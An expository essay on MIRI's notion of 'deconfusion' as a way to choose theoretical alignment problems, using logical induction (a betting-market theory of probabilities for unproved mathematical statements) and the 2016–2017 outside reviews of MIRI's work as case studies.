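# Deconfusion as MIRI's criterion for choosing theoretical alignment problems

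## What MIRI means by deconfusion and how it serves to choose problems

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began using the word "deconfusion" for the aim of its theoretical research on artificial intelligence. The aim was to make ideas that people use loosely when they talk about AI, such as agency, optimization or goals, precise enough to reason with. MIRI's researchers also used deconfusion to judge which research was worth doing, though this use is harder to define. A newcomer to the field can quickly understand what the word means, but it is much less clear that they could use it to pick a good problem.

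By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realized that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the organization's research shifted to that problem. It became MIRI in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics.

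The alignment problem is how to build an AI system that reliably pursues what its makers intend, even if the system is more capable than any human. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

MIRI has since moved away from this kind of theory. Its Agent Foundations team studied, mathematically and philosophically, how an ideal reasoner or agent should work. In June 2024 the team left MIRI to continue independently. According to MIRI's newsletter of that month (2024), it left because Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set it up, doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI now informs policymakers and the public and calls for a global halt to frontier AI development, as described in its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). People outside MIRI still do this theoretical work and have to choose which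 problems to work on.

### The 2018 statement

The main source for the idea is Nate Soares's *2018 Update*, a long post from November 2018. Several MIRI staff wrote it together. Soares's name on it meant that he endorsed all of it, contributed many of the ideas and wrote a fair share of the text, so it is reasonable to read it as the organization's view. He used it to announce a new research programme, whose results MIRI would mostly keep private, to try to explain what the research was for, and to recruit engineers.

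Soares defines deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The LessWrong forum's reference page, *Deconfusion*, distinguishes a narrow use of the word, for MIRI's branch of research, from a broad one that applies to any subject. Soares's examples come mostly from the history of mathematics and physics.

One example is infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor replaced the loose idea with a definition, under which two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Pairing 0 with 8, 1 with 9, 2 with 10 and so on matches the whole numbers with the whole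 numbers from 8 upward, so adding eight members does not change the size of the collection. Removing the numbers from 8 upward from the whole numbers leaves eight numbers, but removing the even numbers, a collection of the same size, leaves infinitely many. Anyone who has learned the definition can therefore see why "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer.

By age twenty, Soares had learned such concepts and was no longer confused, though he did not have Cantor's ability. He concludes that people can pass deconfusion on to others who could never have achieved it themselves. Cantor formalized an informal idea, replacing it with a mathematical definition he could use to prove things.

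Soares's main comparison is between Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it and, in Soares's telling, condensed those pages into three lines. Archimedes, similarly, could solve calculus problems thousands of years before calculus was developed. Soares argues that these fields grew quickly only once formal statements let many researchers share the same idea accurately. He likens MIRI's research in 2018 to Faraday's notes and hopes that someone will formalize it as Maxwell did, though he does not expect alignment to condense so neatly.

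Deconfusion does not have to produce equations. Soares recalls that in 1998, conversations about the dangers of AI went in circles. People objected that the economy was already superintelligent, or that one could unplug the machine, and even those who took the danger seriously, including Yudkowsky, said things that now sound confused. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip those confused conversations by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

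All of Soares's examples are successes viewed in hindsight. He does not include intuitions that once felt just as deep and came to nothing, so the examples do not show how likely such intuitions are to succeed. Unlike MIRI, Faraday also had experiments that other people could repeat long before Maxwell wrote anything down, which gave them good reason to think his notebooks were worth reading.

### From a description to a criterion

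Soares argues for this research because he expects future AI systems to exert enormous optimization on the world, and the stronger the optimization, the more precisely developers must aim it. He cites evolution as a warning. It selected genomes for reproductive success but produced brains that pursue things that were merely correlated with reproductive success, so humans now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Evolution had no model of what it was doing. Developers might likewise reach very capable AI by trial and improvement, without understanding it, and find that the system pursues something other than the target they trained it on. To prevent this, they would need clear concepts of "optimization" and "aiming". Soares considers naming a problem precisely to be half the work of solving it, and he suspects that today's concepts are inadequate.

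Deconfusion becomes a criterion when Soares discusses results. He says that MIRI is generally excited by how much a result deconfuses them, regardless of whether it brings engineering power. His example is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He was pleased that somebody had written down a theory of this kind, which nobody could do a few years earlier, rather than by any single theorem or algorithm in it.

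By the same standard, a problem is worth choosing to the extent that solving it would make people less confused about something they must understand to align AI. Soares never states the rule in this form, but he reasons by it. For example, he sets aside work on making current AI systems more robust because he thinks even large gains there would leave the systems too opaque to align. A newcomer could use the criterion to tell what sort of work MIRI would pass over, but not to choose among many deep-sounding puzzles. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI board member, told Soares that without the concept of deconfusion most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane, which suggests that MIRI relied on it heavily when choosing problems.

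Deconfusion is hard to measure. Soares concedes that, for now, people must discern it "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding lets anyone do. He adds that many at MIRI have long-term models of which short-term feats indicate progress, but he does not describe those models, so readers cannot apply them.

Newcomers who want to learn to recognize a promising confusion need to see what earlier ones looked like before they were resolved, and published papers mostly leave that out. Soares says the natural form for a deconfusion result would be "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", but he knows of no AI venue that would accept it, partly because Y tends to sound obvious once someone has stated it. He apologizes that his own academic papers do a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

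Checking proofs by computer doesn't supply the missing measure either. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes two months of AI-assisted research on when one logical inductor, an idealized reasoner described by logical induction, can trust another. The AI system Claude produced mathematics quickly and verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. But a Lean check shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the definitions capture the idea that originally puzzled people. The post concludes that human discernment remains a bottleneck. If anything, choosing problems has become harder, because impressive-looking mathematics is no longer a sign that somebody thought hard.

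### What the statement gives someone choosing a problem

Soares does name some confusions, starting with "optimization" and "aiming". He says that if someone pressed him to explain either word, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense. In the comments under Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the statement on LessWrong, a reader, John Maxwell, suggested that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In mathematics it means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two have much in common. So a reader could find a specific flaw in a named concept from the text alone, but couldn't tell from the text whether it was the flaw that mattered.

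Soares spends longer on the phrase "reasoning about the real world". The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason about a board. Nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world, even on implausibly large computers, and one reason seems to be that they do not reason about the world at all. Some difficulties of alignment therefore appear only in systems that do, but it is hard to say what the difference is. Reasoning about the world cannot require considering possibilities that literally include reality as it is, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about the world with no idea that physical equations describe it. Perhaps it requires building small representations of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that all these questions are themselves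 confused, and says that he means to point in a direction.

A newcomer can at least copy his way of finding such places, which is to try to explain a term and notice where the wording needs care. But people inside a confusion may not notice that they are talking nonsense, as the conversations of 1998 show. And a newcomer who does notice nonsense may have found only a gap in their own education. The ten-year-old Soares was confused about infinity, but he needed a textbook, since Cantor had done the research long before. Newcomers have to know the field to tell their own confusion from one that the whole field shares.

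Soares also writes that naming the alignment problem precisely is likely to be a serial task, because people cannot resolve some confusions until their understanding of others has matured. This means a researcher can choose the right question and still be unable to make progress on it for another ten years. Soares does not say which confusions come early.

Soares also admits that the idea of deconfusion is "not trivial to transmit". He reports deep misunderstandings among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motives behind them. He says some readers come to share MIRI's outlook only after months or years of exposure, and he ends by suspecting that he has again failed to get key points across. This seems at odds with the example of the fourteen-year-old with a copy of *Superintelligence*. The two are consistent if a finished clarification, such as the Cantor definition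 now in every textbook, is easy to teach but the ability to find the next one is not.

### Taste and tacit knowledge

Soares says that choosing problems takes "taste". MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste from the people it hired, but in 2018 it relaxed this to a fairly close fit because he thought the new programme gave researchers clearer guideposts. In the same post, he tells applicants that they need no doctorate or prior research experience. So MIRI believed that it could find the right taste, or enough of it, in people who had never done research. Soares also says that many of his colleagues arrived with a taste for getting the foundations right, often from a background in physics. This is evidence that taste does not come only from long experience. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could choose problems alone, since recruits would be working beside people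 who had already picked the direction.

Research taste is the ability to tell, before the work is done, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. LessWrong's *Research Taste* calls it an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Here, a productive line of inquiry is one that leads to deconfusion, so a researcher who is wrong about what deconfusion looks like would also misjudge which problems to pursue. Taste is also slow to learn, because it can take years to find out that a problem was badly chosen, whereas a bad experiment may be recognized in a day. A wiki page on agent foundations, also called *Deconfusion*, gives a fair picture of how taste works in the field. It describes researchers as having strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, and should have certain provable properties, before anyone has managed to define them.

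A preference of this kind can fairly be called aesthetic, though Soares does not use the word, because it rests on a trained response and has no outside measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* sets out Immanuel Kant's two conditions for a judgment of taste: it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and it claims to hold for everyone. MIRI's judgments look much like this. Its researchers speak of exciting-feeling lines of inquiry, and they think that people who don't feel the excitement are missing something. Encyclopedia.com's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains how David Hume proposed to settle disputes of taste. He thought that we cannot inspect an object for its beauty, but we can find out by observation who the good judges are and go by their agreement. For a newcomer, that would mean finding the right people to learn from and having some way to recognize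 them. Kant's pure judgment of taste, however, ignores any use the object might have, whereas MIRI wanted clear concepts because it thought human survival might depend on them. Events could therefore, in principle, show that MIRI's taste was bad, though perhaps too late to help anyone choose problems.

A person may judge well without being able to explain the judgment fully. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to say how he kept his balance. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, on the education site infed, traces how the idea also led him to connoisseurship and scientific discovery. When he wrote about discovery, he took up the paradox in Plato's *Meno* of how you can search for something when you do not know what it is. In a passage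 that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, he answers that a "gradient of deepening coherence" shows discoverers where to start, which way to turn and where to stop.

Anyone trying to resolve a confusion faces the problem raised in the *Meno*, because describing the goal precisely would already be most of the solution. Polanyi's appeal to tacit knowledge is attractive but a little too easy, since a mistaken theory can feel more and more coherent to the person building it. Tacit knowledge can still be taught, though. People learn to ride bicycles by practicing, usually while someone holds the saddle.

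### Three claims about the criterion

One might make three claims for deconfusion as a guide to research, and the history of the problems MIRI has worked on can help decide among them.

The most hopeful view is that people can use deconfusion to pick problems. If this is right, a newcomer with general skill in mathematics or programming could read the 2018 statement, look over some candidate problems and choose noticeably better than they would by following fashion or relying on luck. Evidence for this would be a problem that somebody chose in order to resolve a stated confusion, for reasons an outsider could have followed at the time.

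A more modest claim is that people can use deconfusion only to check results. The example of infinity fits this claim well. Anyone who learns Cantor's definition can see that it resolves the puzzle about eight and infinity, but mathematicians in 1700 couldn't have known from the puzzle that it could be solved, or what would solve it. Newcomers would then have to get their problems from somewhere else, such as a mentor or a published list, but could judge the results for themselves.

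People may also be unable to do either without trained judgment. In that case, even a finished theorem would not settle whether a confusion had lifted, and capable outsiders could agree with every line of the proof and still not see what it had made clearer. Soares's remark about abstract arguments is some evidence for this. Deconfusion could still be a real aim, just as a cyclist can balance without being able to describe how, but a newcomer would have to learn it by working alongside someone who already had the judgment.

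## Logical uncertainty: from a confusion to a theorem

Soares cited logical induction as an example of a result that made people less confused. It addresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. The example is unusually easy to study because MIRI's researchers published both their reasons for taking up the problem and what they proved.

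### The digit of π

A mathematician who has never computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability down to 0. The mathematician must therefore answer 0 or 1, and would have to compute the digit to know which.

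*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. The paper illustrates it with someone trying to guess a computer's output. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, thinking longer will not help. The person has to look at the coin, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating afterwards. If the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, there is nothing to observe, and the person's beliefs should change through further thinking. Probability theory does not cover this second kind of uncertainty.

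Mathematicians often reason under logical uncertainty. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They had no principled way to decide by how much.

The obvious repair is to ignore an implication until somebody has proved it. Several people had proposed versions of this, including Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014. The repair removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what probability the digit should have in the meantime, so a reasoner could give it 99% for no reason without breaking any rule.

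### Why MIRI took up the problem

MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), lists logical uncertainty as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. The other three are decision theory, models of a world that contains the agent, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself.

Soares and Fallenstein selected topics on four grounds. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which already had an active research community. It had to be focused, meaning that work on it would help people build aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be a problem that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. Soares and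 Fallenstein thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it was.

Soares and Fallenstein's case for studying logical uncertainty begins with a Rube Goldberg machine in a box. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not someone who knows exactly how the machine is built and still can't say where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complex to follow in their head. An AI system would be in the second person's position whenever it considered the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. Soares and Fallenstein also expected other topics on their list to depend on this one. An agent that is part of its environment can never compute everything about that environment, and an agent comparing its options has to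 consider what would follow if its own program produced an output that it does not in fact produce.

A newcomer in 2014 could have followed much of this. Game theory, Bayesian networks and standard probability theory all assume reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs, as anyone can confirm in a textbook. The four grounds for selection are harder to apply. A newcomer who searched the literature would have found work on probabilities for logical sentences going back to 1955, and might well have decided that the field was crowded. On focus, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory. They replied that without a theory of the ideal case, designers have only intuition to judge whether a practical shortcut is safe. That is reasonable, but it would also justify many other theoretical topics. On tractability, they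 conceded that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable" or possible in a starting assignment of probabilities to sentences.

At least one person who was not on MIRI's staff chose to work on the problem. In April 2014, before contacting MIRI, Scott Garrabrant started a study group on logical uncertainty with Abram Demski. They worked on one existing proposal and gave it up. That August they visited MIRI and talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano, partly about giving a probability of one in ten to a late digit of π. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed that the group look for an algorithm that, with limited computing time each day, gives sensible probabilities to a sequence of sentences it cannot yet prove or disprove. Garrabrant later became the first author of *Logical Induction*.

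This is fairly good evidence that someone outside MIRI could recognize the confusion as worth working on. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer working alone could, since Demski had published a paper on probabilities for logical sentences in 2012.

### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues start by treating probabilities as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share, which pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices.

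Meanwhile, a deductive process keeps proving theorems. The definition requires only a list of sentences that grows from day to day and never shrinks. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, compares this setup to a reasoner who watches a community of mathematicians and programmers while waiting for proofs of claims like "this computer program has a bug in it". The standard mathematical example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. On day n, the list holds every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

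The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader produces a rule that turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. Traders must be efficiently computable, which here means that a trader's running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Defining what it means to beat the market takes care, because many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every "world" that is still open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it stays open as long as it follows the basic rules of logic for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. On any given day, the trader therefore has one possible net worth for each open world. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all open worlds, its net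 worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

The logical induction criterion is then short. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

The criterion adapts an older argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by pointing out that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that guarantees a loss. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this standard is too strict. A bookmaker who knows a logical fact the client does not can always build a Dutch book, so only a client who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmakers to strategies that a computer can produce in reasonable time.

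A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the process proves that at least one of two sentences holds, although neither can be proved individually. A trader who had bought ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents would have spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10 in every world the process has not ruled out. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase. Traders like this one push the market towards consistency, even on sentences that can never be proved or disproved.

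### A worked example

Suppose a simple program prints one sentence a day, forever. Each sentence is provable, but the proofs take a long time to arrive. Suppose also that the market keeps pricing each new sentence at $0.60 on the day it appears.

A trader buys one share for $0.60 and waits. When the deductive process proves the sentence, the share is worth $1 and the trader has gained $0.40. It then buys a share in whichever sentence is new that day and waits again. After a thousand proofs it has gained $400. It never holds more than one share in an unproved sentence, so even in the worst open world its net worth is at most $0.60 below what it has already earned. Its net worth therefore never falls below minus $0.60 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market.

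A logical inductor can therefore price new sentences in the series at $0.60 or less only finitely many times. The same argument works at $0.90, where the trader gains $0.10 a share, and at any other price below $1, so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. This holds even if the sentences are proved long after they appear. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction.

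The limit on unproved shares is essential. Suppose a bolder trader buys a 60-cent share every day without waiting for proofs, and the first proof arrives on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100 and so on. By day 100 it has spent $60 and holds three proved shares worth $3. In the worst open world its other 97 shares are worthless, so it is down $57. By day 1,000 it has spent $600 and has four proved shares, so in the worst open world it is down $596. The trader is right about every sentence and will eventually collect on each share, but its worst-case value keeps falling, so it does not count as exploiting the market. If it did, the criterion would have to count traders that can borrow without limit against proofs nobody has seen.

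The cautious trader is safe but profits slowly. In the same series, it buys the second sentence on day 2 and collects on day 10. On day 11 it buys the eleventh sentence, whose proof arrives on day 10 billion. Its gains are still unbounded, which is all the argument needs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one could profit sooner. But the example shows that the criterion guarantees little about when prices become sensible.

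In the full proof, the trader also has to track which of the sentences it holds shares in are still unproved. Checking this could take longer than its time limit allows, so it checks as many as it can and treats the rest as unproved. It also cannot switch abruptly from buying nothing to buying a whole share when the price crosses a threshold, so it must buy gradually larger fractions as the price falls.

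### Why such a market can exist

The rule against abrupt switching makes the theory possible. Today's prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. For example, a sentence can state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth a dollar, so everyone should buy it. Otherwise it is false and worthless, so everyone should sell. If traders could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, there would be no price at which they did neither. But if their orders must change continuously with the price, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist for all the sentences at once.

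The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct uses this fact. It works from a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and combines the traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. These daily limits never add up to more than one dollar, so the combined trader can never gain more than that. If any individual trader could win without limit, the combined trader would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's bets, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

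### What follows from the criterion

The theorem closest to the original puzzle concerns sequences that look random. One example is the digits of π at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, matching the mathematician's 10%, because a clever trader could exploit any other long-run price. At 7 cents, the trader could keep buying shares, about one in ten of which would pay a dollar, for an average gain of 3 cents each. At 13 cents, it could profit by selling.

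Provability induction also applies to computer programs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Running it to the end proves this for any single input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. A logical inductor comes to give high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the program would take to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, in their telling, had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the next ones.

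"Logical Induction" also proves that logical inductors have a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later assign a sentence a probability of more than 95%, then under that assumption it already assigns the sentence at least 95%. Mathematicians routinely trust their future conclusions this way, but Kurt Gödel's work had shown that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of such trust. The theorem makes an exception for paradoxical sentences like the one about its own price.

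Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two: a computer can run it, and efficient bettors cannot exploit it. Ten others turned out to follow, which the researchers take as evidence that the rule against exploitation captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, much as a single rule against Dutch books supports ordinary probability theory. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper, because a definition tailored to one puzzle would be unlikely to produce ten other desired properties.

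### What it costs and what it leaves open

The algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search, which makes it too slow to use in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" but give no figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices.

The wait for good prices is long, and its length cannot be calculated in general. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of 1. If such a program existed, one could decide whether any sentence was provable by running two searches side by side. The first would look for a proof. The second would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the price was outside the margin. Only the first search could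 succeed for a provable sentence, and the second would succeed for an unprovable one, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually settles somewhere below 1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no general method for deciding provability exists.

The theorem is about an infinite sequence of digits, and a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. So the theory explains why 10% is the right probability to assign in the long run. It does not settle the original puzzle, which was whether anyone should assign 10% today to any given value of the 87,653rd digit of π.

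Some of the other wishes remain unmet, and one is incompatible with the rest. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law should become certain of it. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can do this while also staying consistent in the limit and keeping an open mind about whatever it has not proved or refuted. The algorithm also cannot decide what to think about or be asked to concentrate on, for example, Goldbach's conjecture. It finds new theories only by running through every efficient way of detecting a pattern, which does little to explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

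The most awkward gap is in reasoning about things that are logically impossible. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. Once Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem, logic could no longer give a useful answer, because assuming the theorem false leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. An agent has the same difficulty when it compares actions that its program will never take, which was one of Soares and Fallenstein's reasons for studying logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that a logical inductor assigns reasonable probabilities in such cases before a proof is found, but they have no guarantee of it.

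### Later uses

Later work on logical induction has mostly been theoretical. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version of the original paper, and its title places it within an older philosophical debate. A later tutorial takes programmers through the whole algorithm in Python.

The most recent extension is the 2026 work with Claude on when one logical inductor can trust another. It goes beyond the self-trust theorem because an AI system that builds or relies on a different system needs more than confidence in its own future conclusions. This is close to the 2014 agenda's question of how an agent could trust a smarter successor. In the original paper, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical experiment but left it for others to run. It would use a narrow subject and a small set of fast traders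 to test whether approximate prices come to follow logical patterns.

In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue", though not a full answer, about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. In the same post, Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had been very excited about logical induction and had gone to almost paranoid lengths to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering.

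### The before-and-after test

Soares valued logical induction because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. This comparison has advantages as a test of a finished result, because the theory need not be useful yet and a skeptic can read the definition and check the proofs.

Even so, the test needs some interpretation, because people could write down theories of a sort before 2016. Demski's 2012 algorithm already assigned probabilities to sentences in a way that became consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even a cruder method, which gives every sentence a probability of 0 and changes it to 1 when a proof is found, ends up right about every provable sentence. But nobody had a theory that gave good probabilities to such a wide range of sentences before proofs were found. Saying that no theory existed before 2016 therefore requires having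 already decided that this was the property that counted.

In 2014, only half of the test could be applied. Soares and Fallenstein went through the existing proposals and said what was wrong with them, so anyone could confirm that there was no satisfactory theory. One attractive proposal was impossible for any computer to approximate. But every unsolved problem passes this half of the test, including those that never lead anywhere. The other half required some idea of what success would look like, and Soares and Fallenstein admitted that they did not have one. Two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues still described this as a major obstacle in the field.

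Soares and Fallenstein had used the same kind of comparison to explain what they hoped for. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in chess forces the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could search a branching tree of possible moves, which would have been a great insight to Poe. The example illustrates confusion giving way to clarity well, but it would not have helped anybody in 1836 decide whether chess-playing machines were a promising subject. Soares and Fallenstein themselves wrote that such tools seem obvious in hindsight but "were not clear to foresight".

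A newcomer in 2014 did have a more modest guide, the example of unknown digits of π that Leonard Savage had raised in 1967. Any proposal that could not assign a probability of 10% to each possible value of such a digit was clearly missing something. Garrabrant's project turned that objection into a test that an algorithm could pass or fail. A capable mathematician with no particular interest in MIRI's aims could have used the test to tell better attempts from worse ones.

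Such tests were less helpful for finding the way forward. Hacking had suggested weakening the Dutch book argument to apply to limited reasoners in a 1967 paper, but this was one suggestion among many. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this property and computability together imply ten of the others on the list of seventeen desired properties, which nobody could have told from the list alone.

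So a newcomer could have understood the confusion when MIRI chose to work on it, and can check today that the theorem removes a good part of it. Neither fact shows how much the theorem helps align an AI system, which was the question outside reviewers of MIRI's work had to answer in 2016 and 2017.

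## Outside reviewers judge MIRI's theory, 2016–2017

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and wanted to know whether experienced researchers elsewhere saw value in its theory. Open Philanthropy had found the work unusually hard to assess because MIRI was not part of academia, its topics often fell between subfields, and few people clearly had the background to judge them. The funder therefore organized a long review, which left a detailed public record of how capable outsiders responded to problems MIRI had chosen.

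MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The funder had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to see what an extra researcher might contribute. Four results concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote external reviews. The funder's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, wrote internal ones.

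Logical induction was among the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, saw a presentation and reviewed it. The external reviewers therefore never saw this result, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work.

### What the reviewers thought

The funder asked external reviewers whether the work was new and sound, how long a capable person would need to produce something similar, and how much it improved understanding of how to reason well when one cannot deduce everything. It also asked the advisers whether the obstacle MIRI was trying to remove was a real one for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains reviews of three of the papers.

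Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper did best with the reviewers. It concerns a program that may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will do the same for its own successor, so the program has to trust a proof checker much like its own. Gödel's theorems rule out the simplest form of this trust. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a way around the problem in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs. Each version assumes that a certain number of extremely large sets exist, and it can trust proofs that assume one fewer. The number of sets assumed at the start therefore determines how many generations can use this method.

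This paper's external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately and called the results an important milestone. One of the advisers also found the work impressive but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so they would probably never run into the obstacle.

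Reviewers were less enthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence", one of two papers that led to logical induction. One external reviewer explained the puzzle behind it much as MIRI would have, using the example of a very late digit of π, but was "not extremely impressed" and called the significance of the result largely subjective. Another asked why the properties in the paper were the right ones to study, and suspected that nobody could work out how close the algorithm's current answer was to its final one. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, this reviewer described the researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but said to take this with a huge grain of salt.

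An adviser who reviewed the same paper wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now, but the paper only showed what a system would do eventually. The adviser preferred research like a recent correction to Q-learning, a common way of training AI systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and the correction improved performance. The adviser also relied on research taste, though it differed from MIRI's, and wrote that "Inductive Coherence" "just doesn't feel to my aesthetic" like a deep result that illuminates other things.

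The same adviser saw more promise in MIRI's inability to reconcile its first idea of good reasoning with a second. "Inductive Coherence" made probabilities respect logical relationships between statements, while its companion paper made them follow observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The obvious methods for the two did not fit together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The adviser had therefore picked out the confusion that soon proved fruitful, but this is only modest evidence of independent judgment, because a MIRI blog post had already called it the exciting part.

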